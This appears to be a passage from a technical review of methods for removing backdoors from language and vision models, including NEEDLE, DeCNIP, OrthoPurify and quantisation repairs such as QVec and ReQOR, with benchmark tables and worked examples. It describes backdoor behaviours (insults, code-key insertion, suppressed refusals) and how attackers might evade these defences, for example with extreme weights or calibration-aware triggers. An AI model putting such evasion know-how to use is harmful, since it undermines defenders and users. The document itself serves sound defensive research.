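The simplest edit replaces each output matrix W with W − b(bᵀW), so the layer can no longer write along b. Kim and colleagues tried this on a copy of Gemma-3-4B that insults the user when the prompt contains "BadMagic". The ASR fell from 100% to 5.5%, and average benchmark performance fell by only a relative 0.26%. But the share of 749 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer rose by 14 percentage points, from 47.5%. The same edit raised it by 12.8 points on Qwen3-4B. A defender who checked only MMLU or similar exams would have missed this increase.

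The cause seems to be that the backdoor direction overlaps with directions that control refusal. Kim and colleagues collected 100 pairs of responses to harmful prompts, each with one refusal and one answer, and took the mean difference in activations as the main refusal direction. They measured overlap as cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. The insult backdoor's similarity to the main refusal direction was low, at 0.11 on Gemma and 0.29 on Qwen. But refusal depends on more than one direction, so they added three more that capture most of the remaining variation between pairs. The backdoor direction's similarity to the four-dimensional subspace these directions span was 0.40 on Gemma and 0.59 on Qwen.

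An experiment on Gemma tested whether the three extra directions matter by deleting directions from the model's activations at one layer, using harmful prompts it had refused. Deleting the main direction lowered the refusal rate from 95% to 48%. Deleting only the other three lowered it to 27%, while equally large changes in random directions lowered it to between 64% and 74%.

### Removing the backdoor while preserving refusal

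Let R be a matrix whose columns are the four refusal directions, all of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. NEEDLE first computes the part of b that lies outside the refusal subspace, and then makes the whole edit along that part:

u = b − RRᵀb

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The new weights produce no output along the backdoor direction (bᵀW′ = 0), because bᵀu equals ‖u‖² and the two terms cancel. Their output along every refusal direction is unchanged (RᵀW′ = RᵀW), because u is perpendicular to all of those directions.

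Here is an example with two dimensions, one refusal direction r = (1, 0), and a backdoor direction b = (0.6, 0.8). Take a single column of W, (2, 1). Then bᵀW = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, u = (0, 0.8) and ‖u‖² = 0.64:

| Edit | New column | Projection on b | Projection on r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Remove b alone | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.8 |
| NEEDLE | (2, −1.5) | 0 | 2 |

Removing b alone takes away more than half of this column's contribution to refusal. NEEDLE preserves all of it but requires a larger edit, of length 2.5 instead of 2. In general, an overlap of s multiplies the edit's length by 1/√(1 − s²), so an overlap of 0.59 adds 24% and one of 0.86 nearly doubles the length. Null-space constraints have the same difficulty when the activations to change resemble the protected ones.

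Because each edit also changes the activations that reach later layers, NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order. After each edit, it measures how far the refusal projections have drifted from the received model's and fits a small correction to the layer's MLP output matrix. The correction moves only along directions perpendicular to b so that it doesn't restore the backdoor. In the example, that direction is (1, −0.75), whose projection is 1 on r and 0 on b.

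Kim and colleagues tested the parts of the method on the same Gemma backdoor:

| Version | ASR | Rise in harmful answers (points) | Relative benchmark loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection of refusal | 5.5% | 14.0 | 0.26% |
| One refusal direction protected | 2.0% | 11.6 | 0.67% |
| Four protected, no correction | 2.0% | 6.7 | −0.31% |
| Four protected, with correction | 3.0% | 5.8 | 0.21% |

Most of the benefit came from protecting four directions instead of one. The correction made a difference of six or seven answers out of 749, which is weak evidence that it is worth the effort.

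Editing all 34 layers instead of only the later ones removed this backdoor completely and limited the rise in harmful answers to about two points. But it also increased the relative benchmark loss to 4% and the KL divergence on ordinary prompts from 0.05 to 0.22.

### NEEDLE compared with retraining

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four repairs that involve fine-tuning: ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples, CROW, BD-VAX from Li and Kim, and OSFT, which trains the model to ignore the known trigger. The table shows averages over six attacks, with the figure for Gemma-3-4B first in each cell and the one for Qwen3-4B second. Negative losses are improvements:

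| Repair | ASR | KL on benign prompts | Relative benchmark loss | Rise in harmful answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | 1.7% / 5.0% | 0.03 / 0.11 | 0.5% / 0.7% | 4.0 / −3.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3% / 65.4% | 0.54 / 0.57 | −0.8% / −2.0% | 1.4 / −2.4 |
| OSFT | 29.4% / 29.6% | 0.50 / 0.55 | −0.7% / −1.9% | 6.0 / 3.4 |
| CROW | 5.0% / 63.3% | 0.64 / 0.38 | 14.8% / 4.5% | 19.8 / 3.6 |
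| BD-VAX | 37.6% / 27.8% | 0.73 / 0.69 | −1.6% / −3.9% | 6.5 / 1.4 |

The paper also describes BEEAR but gives no results for it. BEEAR searches for small changes to a model's internal representations that cause unwanted responses, then trains the model to respond safely even when those changes are applied.

NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR and changed ordinary outputs least, as measured by KL divergence from the backdoored model. Improvements over that model also increase the divergence, though. Three of the four fine-tuning methods raised benchmark scores, probably by undoing some of the damage from the attack, while NEEDLE left the models about as capable as before.

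OSFT is the fairest comparison, because it also uses the trigger. NEEDLE's average ASR is lower than OSFT's entirely because of the four backdoors that insert a key into code, two on each model. NEEDLE reduced their ASR to 0%, while OSFT left it at 84% to 92%. But the OSFT training used general instructions, and these backdoors respond only to requests for code. NEEDLE estimated their directions from coding prompts, so OSFT might have done much better with similar prompts.

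On the other eight backdoors, OSFT left an ASR of at most 1%, compared with up to 15.5% for NEEDLE. NEEDLE did worst on the four that make the model refuse harmless requests, because it protects refusal, the very behaviour these backdoors trigger. However, it was the safer repair for these four, raising the share of harmful answers by 2 to 9 points, compared with 12 to 19 for OSFT. Some rise is expected, because such a backdoor can also suppress harmful answers.

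The average improvement in safety on Qwen after NEEDLE is misleading because it comes from one insult backdoor, for which harmful answers fell by 28.5 points from an unusually high 57%. Over the other five attacks, harmful answers rose by an average of 1.2 points.

NEEDLE also worked on three more models with the insult backdoor. The ASR fell from 100% to 0.5% on Gemma-3-12B, and to 5% and 2% on copies of the two smaller models that had been backdoored by training all the weights. The KL divergence was 0.01 in each case.

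### When the trigger is unknown

NEEDLE's main assumption is that the defender already knows the trigger, since they need it to compute the triggered mean.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used about 800 backdoored models to test how well a defender can find triggers when they know what kind of behaviour to look for but have no clean model or training data. The most successful method inserted about 24,000 candidate strings into prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by attack success rate (ASR). The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. However, the researchers had added the real trigger to the list of candidates. A defender who didn't know the trigger could try every individual token in the vocabulary, but not every phrase.

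Gradient-based searches for a trigger never recovered the real one. They found jailbreaks instead, which can work whether or not the model has a backdoor. A high attack success rate (ASR) is therefore poor evidence that a string is the trigger. On one Llama-3.1-8B model with a backdoor that suppresses refusals, the median non-trigger candidate had an ASR of 53%.

A defender who has the weights from before fine-tuning can look for the backdoor in the weight changes instead. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that caption images or answer questions about them. In most of its tests, the attacker had fine-tuned only the adapter, a small module that passes image features to the language model.

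Their method, OrthoPurify, fine-tunes a copy of the original weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples. For each weight matrix, it compares the ten main input directions of this clean change with those of the suspect change. Most of them match closely, but a few directions in the suspect change are nearly perpendicular to all the clean ones. OrthoPurify collects those that differ by more than 50° in a matrix D and removes them:

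W′ = W − (W − W₀)DDᵀ,

where W₀ is the original matrix. For any input along a removed direction, the layer goes back to doing exactly what it did before fine-tuning.

The attack success rate (ASR) fell to 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. In the 12 tests with questions about images, accuracy rose in six and fell in six, and the largest drop was from 70.2% to 61.4%. Some alternatives did far worse. In one test, ANP, an older method that prunes neurons that appear sensitive to backdoors, lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 0.1% and still left an ASR of 99%.

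OrthoPurify treats any main direction that is missing from the clean change as suspect. Like merging with a clean model, it could therefore remove a legitimate skill that the clean examples don't cover, and it would miss a backdoor already in W₀.

### DeCNIP: damping the neurons that a trigger activates

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, look for neurons instead of directions. Their method, DeCNIP, targets backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. It searches for a substitute trigger with the same effect as the real one, so it doesn't need the real trigger.

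The search uses 50 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. It starts by putting the string "!!!" in front of the harmful prompts, then uses gradients to repeatedly swap tokens in the string so that the model's outputs resemble those for harmless prompts. Li and colleagues chose this goal because they had found a trigger makes the activations for harmful prompts look more like those for harmless ones. The resulting strings were mostly gibberish, but they worked about as well as the real triggers. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average attack success rate was 80% with these strings and 82% with the real triggers.

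The search keeps a string only if its success rate reaches 90% of the original trigger's. A real defender couldn't measure the original trigger's rate, which undermines the claim that the defender needs no knowledge of the trigger. A fixed threshold would avoid this problem but might accept weaker strings.

DeCNIP then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful prompts that contain a substitute trigger with its normal level, which is the average over harmless prompts and harmful prompts without a trigger. It flags a neuron if the trigger raises a positive activation by more than both an absolute and a relative threshold. In two of each MLP's three weight matrices, it also flags neurons whose activation changes sign by a large enough amount. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the thresholds for a rise were 1 and 25%. A neuron that goes from 2 to 3.5 exceeds both, but one that goes from 8 to 9.5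 isn't flagged under this rule because it rises by only 19%. DeCNIP flagged about 0.1% of neurons. It multiplies the flagged neurons' weights by a damping factor α of 0.1.

Li and colleagues tested DeCNIP on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using four attacks on each. With the original triggers, the average ASR fell from 65.2% to 2.5%. The highest ASR after the repair was 16%, for one attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Average scores on HumanEval, the programming test, fell by less than three percentage points on every model. The loss was larger in open-ended conversation, where Llama-3.1-8B's average rating from GPT-4o fell from 7.9 to 7.2 out of 10.

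A general pruning method designed to make models smaller left an average attack success rate of 30% and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's HumanEval score from 49% to 2%. Pruning without regard to what the weights do can therefore destroy a model's coding ability while leaving much of the backdoor in place.

DeCNIP and NEEDLE have not been tested on the same backdoors. DeCNIP's search depends on harmful prompts, so it would not find a backdoor that inserts a key into code. Kim and colleagues did not test NEEDLE on backdoors that unlock harmful answers. The overlap with refusal might be even greater for these backdoors, because their purpose is to suppress refusal.

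### When the same neurons do ordinary work

The neurons that DeCNIP flags also serve ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues showed this by varying the damping factor for one of the attacks:

| Damping factor α | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR | HumanEval | Qwen3-8B: ASR | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no repair) | 86.5% | 48.9% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | 15.3% | 48.8% | 68.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 48.5% | 41.7% | 79.5% |
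| 0.1 | 1.0% | 47.9% | 4.7% | 79.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 0 (full removal) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Removing a tenth of a percent of the neurons almost completely destroyed both models' ability to write programs. Scaling those neurons to a tenth of their strength (α = 0.1) preserved nearly all of that ability and still suppressed the backdoor. The choice of α therefore matters a great deal, but the paper lists it as 0.01 in one place, while its main results match those for 0.1.

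DeCNIP may flag useful neurons because of how it defines a normal activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on harmless prompts and 0 on harmful ones, so its normal level is 2. If a trigger makes the model treat a harmful prompt as harmless, the activation rises to 4. This exceeds both thresholds, so DeCNIP damps the neuron, even though 4 is its usual activation on harmless prompts. Requiring the activation to be unusual for both kinds of prompt would spare such neurons, but might also spare some that the backdoor needs.

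Choosing α is easier than choosing a level of random noise. In these tests, lowering α always lowered the ASR, so a defender can reduce α until just before ordinary scores begin to fall. Those scores should include a programming test, because on Llama-3.1-8B at α = 0.01, programming collapsed while the score for answering everyday instructions fell only from 73% to 65%.

Older pruning defences assume that the backdoor uses different neurons from ordinary tasks. Fine-Pruning, for example, removes neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes attacks for which this assumption fails. The attacker changes some training examples but leaves their labels correct, so the network learns the trigger with the same neurons it uses for clean examples. The experiments used spiking neural networks, which process information as brief pulses. Pruning the least active neurons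 until clean accuracy had fallen by four points did not reliably weaken the backdoor, and in three cases the attack success rate did not change. Unlike these older defences, *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) looks for parameters that are critical to both the backdoor and the main task.

The overlap between a backdoor and ordinary abilities also depends on what the backdoor does. Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads or half the MLP layers from their backdoored language models. For backdoors that suppress refusals, the average attack success rate fell from about 21% to 10% when they removed heads and to 7% when they removed MLP layers, while the models kept about 75% of their original MMLU score. They conclude that these backdoors are more localised than general knowledge. But the models' MMLU scores had fallen to between 43% and 45%, so they had lost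 a large part of their measurable knowledge.

Backdoors that make the model's answers strongly negative were harder to separate from its other abilities. Removing half the heads or layers lowered their attack success rate (ASR) from 46% to about 26% and the MMLU score from 58% to about 44%. With 90% removed, the MMLU score was no better than chance, but the ASR rose to between 61% and 81%.

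## Repairing models that turn malicious when quantised

With a quantisation-conditioned backdoor, the full-precision model is harmless even on inputs that contain a trigger, so the defender can use it as a reference. The defender can run the full-precision and quantised models on the same inputs, compare them layer by layer, and adjust the quantised model until it behaves like the full-precision one. Removing the backdoor and preserving ordinary abilities are then largely the same task, because the full-precision model is both harmless and capable.

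### Limits of the full-precision reference

Restoring a quantised model's full-precision behaviour also preserves any fault in that behaviour, such as an ordinary backdoor that is active at full precision. For example, Seo and colleagues built one Gemma-2-2B model that was meant to answer harmful requests only after 8-bit rounding, but its full-precision version already answered 67% of them. They left the model out of their results, but restoring its full-precision behaviour would have preserved that fault. Yang and colleagues exclude attacks that tamper with the quantisation software instead of the model from the scope of their defence.

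Having the harmless full-precision model as a reference does not make the repair trivial. Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest grid value, so the malicious model already has the closest weights to the harmless model that the grid allows. The defender must either choose grid values that are further away but reproduce the harmless behaviour better, or add a correction that lies outside the grid.

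### Rounding some weights the other way

A defender can flip a weight, meaning round it to the farther of its two neighbouring grid values instead of the nearer one. In *Nearest is Not Dearest*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) used flipping in EFRAP, which they developed for image classifiers and describe as the first practical defence against these backdoors.

The researchers reasoned that the attacker encodes the backdoor in the rounding errors, so the weights with the largest errors should matter most. They tested this by flipping up to 10% of the weights in ResNet-18 networks with a backdoor from an attack called PQBackdoor. At 8 bits, flipping the 10% with the largest errors reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero and affected clean accuracy much less. Flipping the weights with the smallest errors was less effective. At 4 bits, the results fluctuated and accuracy sometimes fell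 severely.

Weights with large errors are also the cheapest to flip. If neighbouring grid values are a distance s apart and a weight's rounding error has size x, flipping the weight changes the size of the error to s − x. The squared error rises by

(s − x)² − x² = s(s − 2x).

A weight halfway between two grid values has x = s/2, so flipping it adds no squared rounding error. Flipping a weight exactly on a grid value adds s². The gap s is many times wider on a 4-bit grid than on an 8-bit one, which probably explains why flipping the same share of weights did more harm at 4 bits.

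EFRAP limits the harm by taking each layer's outputs into account. For every weight, it learns a number C between 0 (round down) and 1 (round up) by minimising the sum of three terms:

- Flipping: Σ Eᵢ × D(Cᵢ, 1 − Rᵢ), where Rᵢ is the ordinary rounding choice (0 or 1), Eᵢ is the size of the rounding error and D is the cross-entropy. This term rewards the opposite choice, most strongly for weights with large errors.
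- Activation preservation: (Wx − Q(W)x)², the squared change in the layer's output for calibration inputs x.
- A penalty: Σ (1 − 4(Cᵢ − ½)²), which is zero only when every C is exactly 0 or 1.

The activation term can favour a flip too, because rounding errors can cancel. Suppose a layer multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, by weights of 2.6 and 5.6 and adds the results, giving 8.2. Rounding both weights to the nearest whole number gives 3 + 6 = 9. Rounding the second weight down instead gives 3 + 5 = 8, which is much closer to 8.2, even though that weight is now further from its original value.

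The importance of this term is clear from tests on a 4-bit ResNet-18 with PQBackdoor, using CIFAR-10:

| Version | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 81.3% | 96.7% |
| Flipping term only | 51.5% | 5.7% |
| Flipping and activation preservation | 84.4% | 1.7% |
| All three terms | 85.2% | 2.3% |

Flipping alone removed most of the backdoor but also much of the network's ability to classify clean images. With activation preservation added, accuracy was higher than before the repair. Li and colleagues suggest that the backdoor had taken up part of the quantised network's limited capacity. Better rounding may also have contributed, since the activation term favours rounding choices whose errors cancel.

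Across three attacks, two datasets and both levels of compression, EFRAP left an ASR of at most 4.3% and raised clean accuracy in all 12 cases. It needed unlabelled clean images equal to 1% of the training set, and took about seven minutes to quantise a ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet on one graphics card. Li and colleagues also trained a backdoor to survive when every weight flips. The backdoor had an ASR of 98.6% under that condition, but EFRAP reduced it to 1.7%, probably because EFRAP flips only some of the weights.

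### Matching the full-precision activations

EFRAP combines flipping with a term that keeps activations close to the full-precision model's. Much the same team built a second defence that uses activations alone, described in *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024). They first looked for neurons that the backdoor depends on by removing 1,000 random neurons, one at a time, from a ResNet-18 with PQBackdoor and checking how much the backdoor weakened. Quantisation clearly shifted the activations of the neuron most important to the backdoor but hardly changed those of the least important one. The shift was largest on triggered images but was also visible on clean ones.

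A defender can correct some of the backdoor's effect without knowing the trigger. Layer-wise activation correction (LAC) adjusts the model's underlying weights one layer at a time, until each quantised layer's output is close to the full-precision layer's output for the same input. It doesn't need labels, because the full-precision network supplies the target. Unlike EFRAP, it works on a model that the user has already quantised, so it is compatible with any quantisation method.

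Li and colleagues found that LAC converged faster and was more stable when 10% or all of the calibration images contained the trigger than when all of them were clean. With an ordinary backdoor, by contrast, penalising changes to the model's outputs on triggered inputs preserves the attack.

A defender rarely has triggered images, but LAC can approximate their effect using the network's batch normalisation layers, which store the average and variance of activations during training. Some training images contained the trigger, so the stored values reflect both clean and triggered inputs. LAC slightly alters the activations from clean images to bring their averages and variances closer to the stored values. This step won't transfer to current language models, because their normalisation layers don't store these values.

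In tests by Yang and colleagues, LAC and EFRAP both did poorly on a 4-bit MobileNetV2 for Tiny-ImageNet, leaving attack success rates of 37% and 39% respectively and lowering clean accuracy from 33% to about 20%. Seo and colleagues point out an additional difficulty with language models, which generate text one token at a time, so small differences caused by rounding accumulate as the text gets longer.

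### Subtracting the rounding shift

QVec, the method of Yang and colleagues, flips weights without examining any activations. It moves the full-precision weights against the rounding shift δ = Q(W) − W and rounds again:

W′ = W − αδ, and the user runs Q(W′).

Here is the effect on a grid of whole numbers with α = 0.3:

| Original weight | Rounds to | Shift δ | Corrected weight | Now rounds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
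| 2.10 | 2 | −0.10 | 2.13 | 2 |
| 2.30 | 2 | −0.30 | 2.39 | 2 |
| 2.42 | 2 | −0.42 | 2.546 | 3 |
| 2.58 | 3 | +0.42 | 2.454 | 2 |
| 2.70 | 3 | +0.30 | 2.61 | 3 |

Only the two weights near the midpoint flip. In general, the corrected weight lies at a distance of (1 + α)|δ| from its old grid value, because Q(W) − W′ = δ + αδ. On a uniform grid with step s, the weight flips if this distance exceeds s/2, which means

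|δ| > s / (2(1 + α)).

For α = 0.3, the threshold is 0.385s. If the error sizes are evenly spread between 0 and 0.5s, the share of weights above the threshold is 1 − 0.385/0.5, or 23%. For any α up to 1, the share is f = α/(1 + α).

The cost of these flips follows from the earlier formula. Each flip raises the squared error by s(s − 2x), and averaging this over all the weights gives a rise of s²f²/2. Without flips, the mean squared error is s²/12, so the relative rise is 6f²:

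| α | Share of weights that flip | Rise in mean squared rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.4 | 29% | 49% |
| 1 | 50% | 150% |

QVec's flips raise the error by 32%, whereas flipping a random 23% of the weights would raise it by 138%, so QVec selects flips that add relatively little error. The calculation assumes that the grid stays fixed, which is true when each block's largest weight sets the scale. That weight already lies on the grid, so the correction does not shift it, and for α below 1 the correction cannot push any other weight past it.

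The grid values of the 4-bit formats NF4 and FP4 are closer together near zero, so the threshold depends on which gap contains the weight. Errors in the wider gaps are also less evenly spread, because large weights are rarer. The percentages in the table are therefore only a rough guide for these formats.

Yang and colleagues instead justify the correction as an approximate way to shrink the distance between the weights and their rounded versions. On a uniform grid it increases that distance, because it moves every weight away from its original grid value. With α = 0.3 and evenly spread rounding errors, the mean squared distance between W′ and Q(W′) is about 27% larger than between W and Q(W).

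A better explanation may be that the correction flips the weights the attacker most needed. The attacker makes the full-precision model harmless by training its weights to move within their rounding intervals. The weights that this training pushes hardest should end up at the edge of their intervals, where the rounding error is largest. Flipping such a weight moves it further in the direction that made the model harmless.

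The flip calculation also helps explain the control experiment in which Yang and colleagues shuffled the correction within each layer. Shuffling makes the push on each weight unrelated to that weight's rounding error, so half the pushes are in the wrong direction. If the errors are evenly spread, the shuffled correction flips only α/4 of the weights, or 7.5% at α = 0.3. At its best setting, α = 0.8, it flips 20%, compared with 17% to 29% for the original correction at its best settings. The number of flips could therefore explain much of the difference in the best α, but not why the shuffled correction was less effective.

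### What QVec damages and what it misses

QVec harms language models more than its higher rounding error alone can explain. In tests by Seo and colleagues with α = 0.3, it lowered the average MMLU score of clean models by only 0.5 percentage points. On attacked models, the average loss was 4.9 to 11.4 points. If an attack leaves many weights at the edges of their intervals, QVec flips more than 23% of them. The effects of these flips may also add up instead of cancelling, because they all oppose the shift that the attacker designed.

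Repair can reduce a model's general abilities much more when the quantisation is coarser. Seo and colleagues used QVec to repair copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B that inserted a brand name into their answers. In one test at 8 bits, the repair lowered the MMLU score from 56.9% to 55.2%. With the same attack in the 4-bit NF4 format, it lowered the score from 55.2% to 38.3%.

One way to reduce the damage might be to correct only part of the model. Yang and colleagues divided the 18 blocks of Gemma-2B into three groups of six and applied QVec to one group at a time. ASR fell sharply at an α of about 0.4 when they corrected only the first or second group, and more gradually when they corrected only the last. The backdoor seems to depend on shifts throughout the network, and undoing them in one part can be enough to disrupt it. The test measured only the attack, not whether a partial correction preserves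 more of the model's abilities.

QVec's search accepts a value of α only if the corrected model keeps at least 95% (or, in a stricter version, 98%) of its previous accuracy, both before and after rounding. If no value passes, it sets α to zero, which leaves the backdoor in place. This happened with the stricter version on a 4-bit ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet. With the 95% limit, the correction lowered the ASR from 97% to 10% and reduced accuracy by about two points.

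Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who anticipated QVec and used extreme weights to stretch the quantisation grid. On Gemma-2B, the attacked model inserted a brand name into 89.7% of its answers. QVec reduced this to 0.33% and lowered the MMLU score from 36.7% to 36.1%. On 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifiers, QVec reduced the attack success rate from 92% to 8%. The extreme weights had already lowered these classifiers' clean accuracy from 90% to 61%, so this attack would be easy to notice.

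Other uses of extreme weights can defeat QVec. If an extreme weight makes s very large, most other weights in its block round to zero. Their rounding errors equal their small original values, which are well below 0.385s, so QVec does not flip them. An attacker can use this to disable a part of the network that was suppressing malicious behaviour, as in the outlier-injection attack that Seo and colleagues tested.

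### Choosing the rounding of a language model

FlipGuard, a 2026 defence by Zheng and colleagues, also targets weights with large rounding errors. Seo and colleagues say it modifies these weights directly. They ran it with k = 15%, presumably the share of weights it modifies. On a uniform grid, flipping the 15% of weights with the largest errors would raise the mean squared rounding error by about 14%, less than QVec does at α = 0.3. But FlipGuard lowered the average MMLU score of clean models by 1.6 points, compared with 0.5 for QVec, so it may change the weights by more than one grid step.

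EFRAP's tests exposed the weakness of choosing weights by rounding error alone, since some of those weights also matter for ordinary tasks. According to Seo and colleagues, FlipGuard's designers used attack results to help choose its settings, as Yang and colleagues did for QVec.

The same team's other defence, QuantGuard, takes the outputs into account (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Breaking the Rounding Trap*). It adjusts the model before quantisation by learning a continuous variable for each rounding choice. The training aims to reverse the rounding of weights with large errors, keep the output distribution consistent, and keep the weights close to their original values. The user can then apply an ordinary quantisation method unchanged.

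These three aims closely match the removal term, output penalty and distance penalty in the general repair loss. The removal term needs no trigger or malicious examples, because the rounding errors indicate which choices to reverse. QuantGuard resembles EFRAP in this respect, but it constrains the output distribution, which is what a language model ultimately produces.

Zheng and colleagues tested QuantGuard on six language models in 8-bit, FP4 and NF4 formats. They report that it lowered attack success rates to about the level of clean models while largely preserving benchmark scores. The average MMLU score of the clean models tested by Seo and colleagues stayed at 59.2%, so QuantGuard seems safe to use as a precaution.

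QuantGuard needs more data and computation than QVec. Seo and colleagues ran it with 1,000 harmless examples, as in the original work, and it optimises the rounding choices through repeated gradient steps. It can also only choose values on the grid. If an attacker has stretched the grid until most weights in a block round to zero, choosing between neighbouring values may not be enough to restore what the block computed.

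### Adding back part of what rounding removed

ReQOR, the defence by Seo and colleagues, leaves the rounded weights unchanged and adds a small correction to the output of each weight matrix in the network. It uses the full-precision model to calculate the correction, but the user doesn't need that model afterwards.

The defender cannot find the right correction simply by running both models on the same prompt and comparing a module's outputs. Earlier modules have already changed the activations that reach it, so the comparison mixes their errors with its own. Suppose a module multiplies its input by 2.0 at full precision and by 1.9 after rounding. In the full-precision model its input is 10, but in the rounded model it is 12 because of errors further back:

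| Comparison | Full-precision output | Rounded output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own input | 2.0 × 10 = 20 | 1.9 × 12 = 22.8 | −2.8 |
| The same input, 12 | 2.0 × 12 = 24 | 1.9 × 12 = 22.8 | +1.2 |

The first comparison suggests that the module's output is too high. In fact, its own rounding makes the output too low, and the excess comes from earlier modules. ReQOR uses the second comparison, which Seo and colleagues call the same-state operator discrepancy:

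c(z) = W_F z − W_Q z,

where W_F and W_Q are the full-precision and rounded weights and z is an input that the module receives in the rounded model.

To collect these differences, ReQOR gives the rounded model 50 harmless prompts and lets it generate up to 16 tokens for each. It then applies a singular value decomposition to each module's differences. This procedure finds the direction in the module's output that accounts for the largest share of the total squared difference. It then finds the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. ReQOR keeps the first r directions as the columns of a matrix B, each of length 1, and repairs the module's output:

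repaired output = W_Q z + BBᵀ(W_F z − W_Q z).

The matrix BBᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. Suppose the full-precision output is (5.0, 3.0), the rounded output is (3.0, 2.9), and B contains only the direction (1, 0). The repaired output is then (5.0, 2.9). It matches what the full-precision module would produce from the same input along the chosen directions, and the rounded module's output along all the others.

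The full-precision weights appear in this formula, but the defender can do that part of the calculation in advance. If A = Bᵀ(W_F − W_Q), the repaired output becomes

W_Q z + B(Az).

A and B form a small adapter, similar in shape to LoRA, that the user stores alongside the rounded weights. ReQOR computes them directly, without gradient training or a penalty strength to choose. The defender still has to choose r, which Seo and colleagues fixed at 32 without looking at attack results. They also tested a full version that keeps every direction found in the calibration data.

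ReQOR should also reduce the ordinary effects of rounding, because it restores the full-precision computation whether or not the model was attacked. On clean models, the full version raised the average MMLU score from 59.3% to 60.7%. Most of the other repairs reduce ability somewhat in exchange for security, whereas ReQOR recovers ability but needs extra memory.

### Which directions to restore

ReQOR works only if the differences on harmless prompts reveal the directions that matter for the backdoor. To check this, Seo and colleagues compared three attacked models with clean versions of the same models. The differences were 15% to 21% larger in the attacked models. They were also more concentrated, with the leading direction accounting for 32% to 40% of the total squared difference, compared with 16% to 25% in the clean models.

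They then restored different sets of 32 directions in the attacked models. The number of available directions averaged between about 675 and 845 per module. The table gives the ASR, averaged over three compression formats:

| Backdoor and model | No repair | Top 32 | Random 32 | Bottom 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand name in answers, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.4% | 0% | 64.3% | 75.1% |
| Refusing harmless requests, Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8% | 0% | 12.4% | 15.8% |
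| Answering harmful requests, Gemma-2-2B | 88.9% | 0% | 85.4% | 86.2% |

Restoring the top 32 directions removed the backdoor in every case, while restoring the others left most of it in place. This is good evidence that a small adapter can be enough if it contains the right directions. It doesn't show that these directions are specific to the backdoor, because they account for far more of the total difference than the others, so restoring them also repairs more of the general damage from rounding.

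A second test compared ReQOR's directions with the largest directions in the raw weight error, W_F − W_Q. With one direction per module, the average ASR was 0% using ReQOR's directions and 30% using the raw ones. With more raw directions per module, it fell to 2.2% with four and 0.7% with 32. The raw weight error includes changes that hardly affect the output for typical inputs. ReQOR takes the inputs into account, so it needs fewer directions.

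Seo and colleagues prove that under matched conditions ReQOR gives the same correction as QERA and EoRA, two existing methods that already used this weighting by inputs to recover accuracy after quantisation. In a test on an 8-bit Gemma-2-2B with one direction per module, the most exact version of QERA also lowered the ASR to 0% when it used activations from text that the rounded model had generated, but left it at 6.7% with activations from the full-precision model. A diagonal approximation of QERA, which needs less computation because it ignores correlations between inputs, left the ASR at about 43% in both cases, which shows that such approximations can miss important combinations of inputs.

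Software that already uses the exact correction to recover accuracy might therefore remove some backdoors as a side effect, particularly if it takes its activations from the rounded model. ReQOR also worked better with those activations. With one direction per module, the average ASR over nine test cases was 0% when the rounded model generated the calibration text. When the full-precision model generated it, the average was 2.4% and the worst case was 12.7%.

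For the three backdoors in the table, the ASR was zero whether Seo and colleagues used general instructions, everyday conversations, mathematics problems or programming tasks as the harmless prompts. For two backdoors that were harder to remove, the full version left an ASR of at most 1.7% with every set of prompts. With 32 directions, the ASR ranged from 1.1% to 10.9%, and programming tasks gave the worst results for both backdoors.

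The main untested threat is an attacker who knows that the defender will calibrate on harmless prompts. Such an attacker could try to make rounding change the model very little on those prompts but much more on others. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such attacks. An attacker might start with a backdoor that requires both quantisation and a trigger in the prompt, because it can remain inactive throughout calibration.

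### The memory cost of a repair

EFRAP, LAC, QVec, FlipGuard and QuantGuard produce an ordinary quantised model, so their repairs take no extra memory when the model runs. But ReQOR stores an adapter for every module. For a matrix with m inputs and n outputs, an adapter with r directions adds r(m + n) numbers. With 2,000 inputs, 11,000 outputs and 32 directions, that is 416,000 numbers alongside 22 million weights, or about 1.9%. The adapter's share of memory is larger than this, because its numbers have higher precision than the rounded weights.

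Seo and colleagues measured the total size of the repaired models, averaged over four models and three compression formats:

| Version | Memory |
|---|---|
| Full precision, 32 bits per weight | 9.74 GiB |
| Quantised, no repair | 2.81 GiB |
| Quantised, ReQOR with 32 directions | 2.90 GiB |
| Quantised, full ReQOR | 4.90 GiB |

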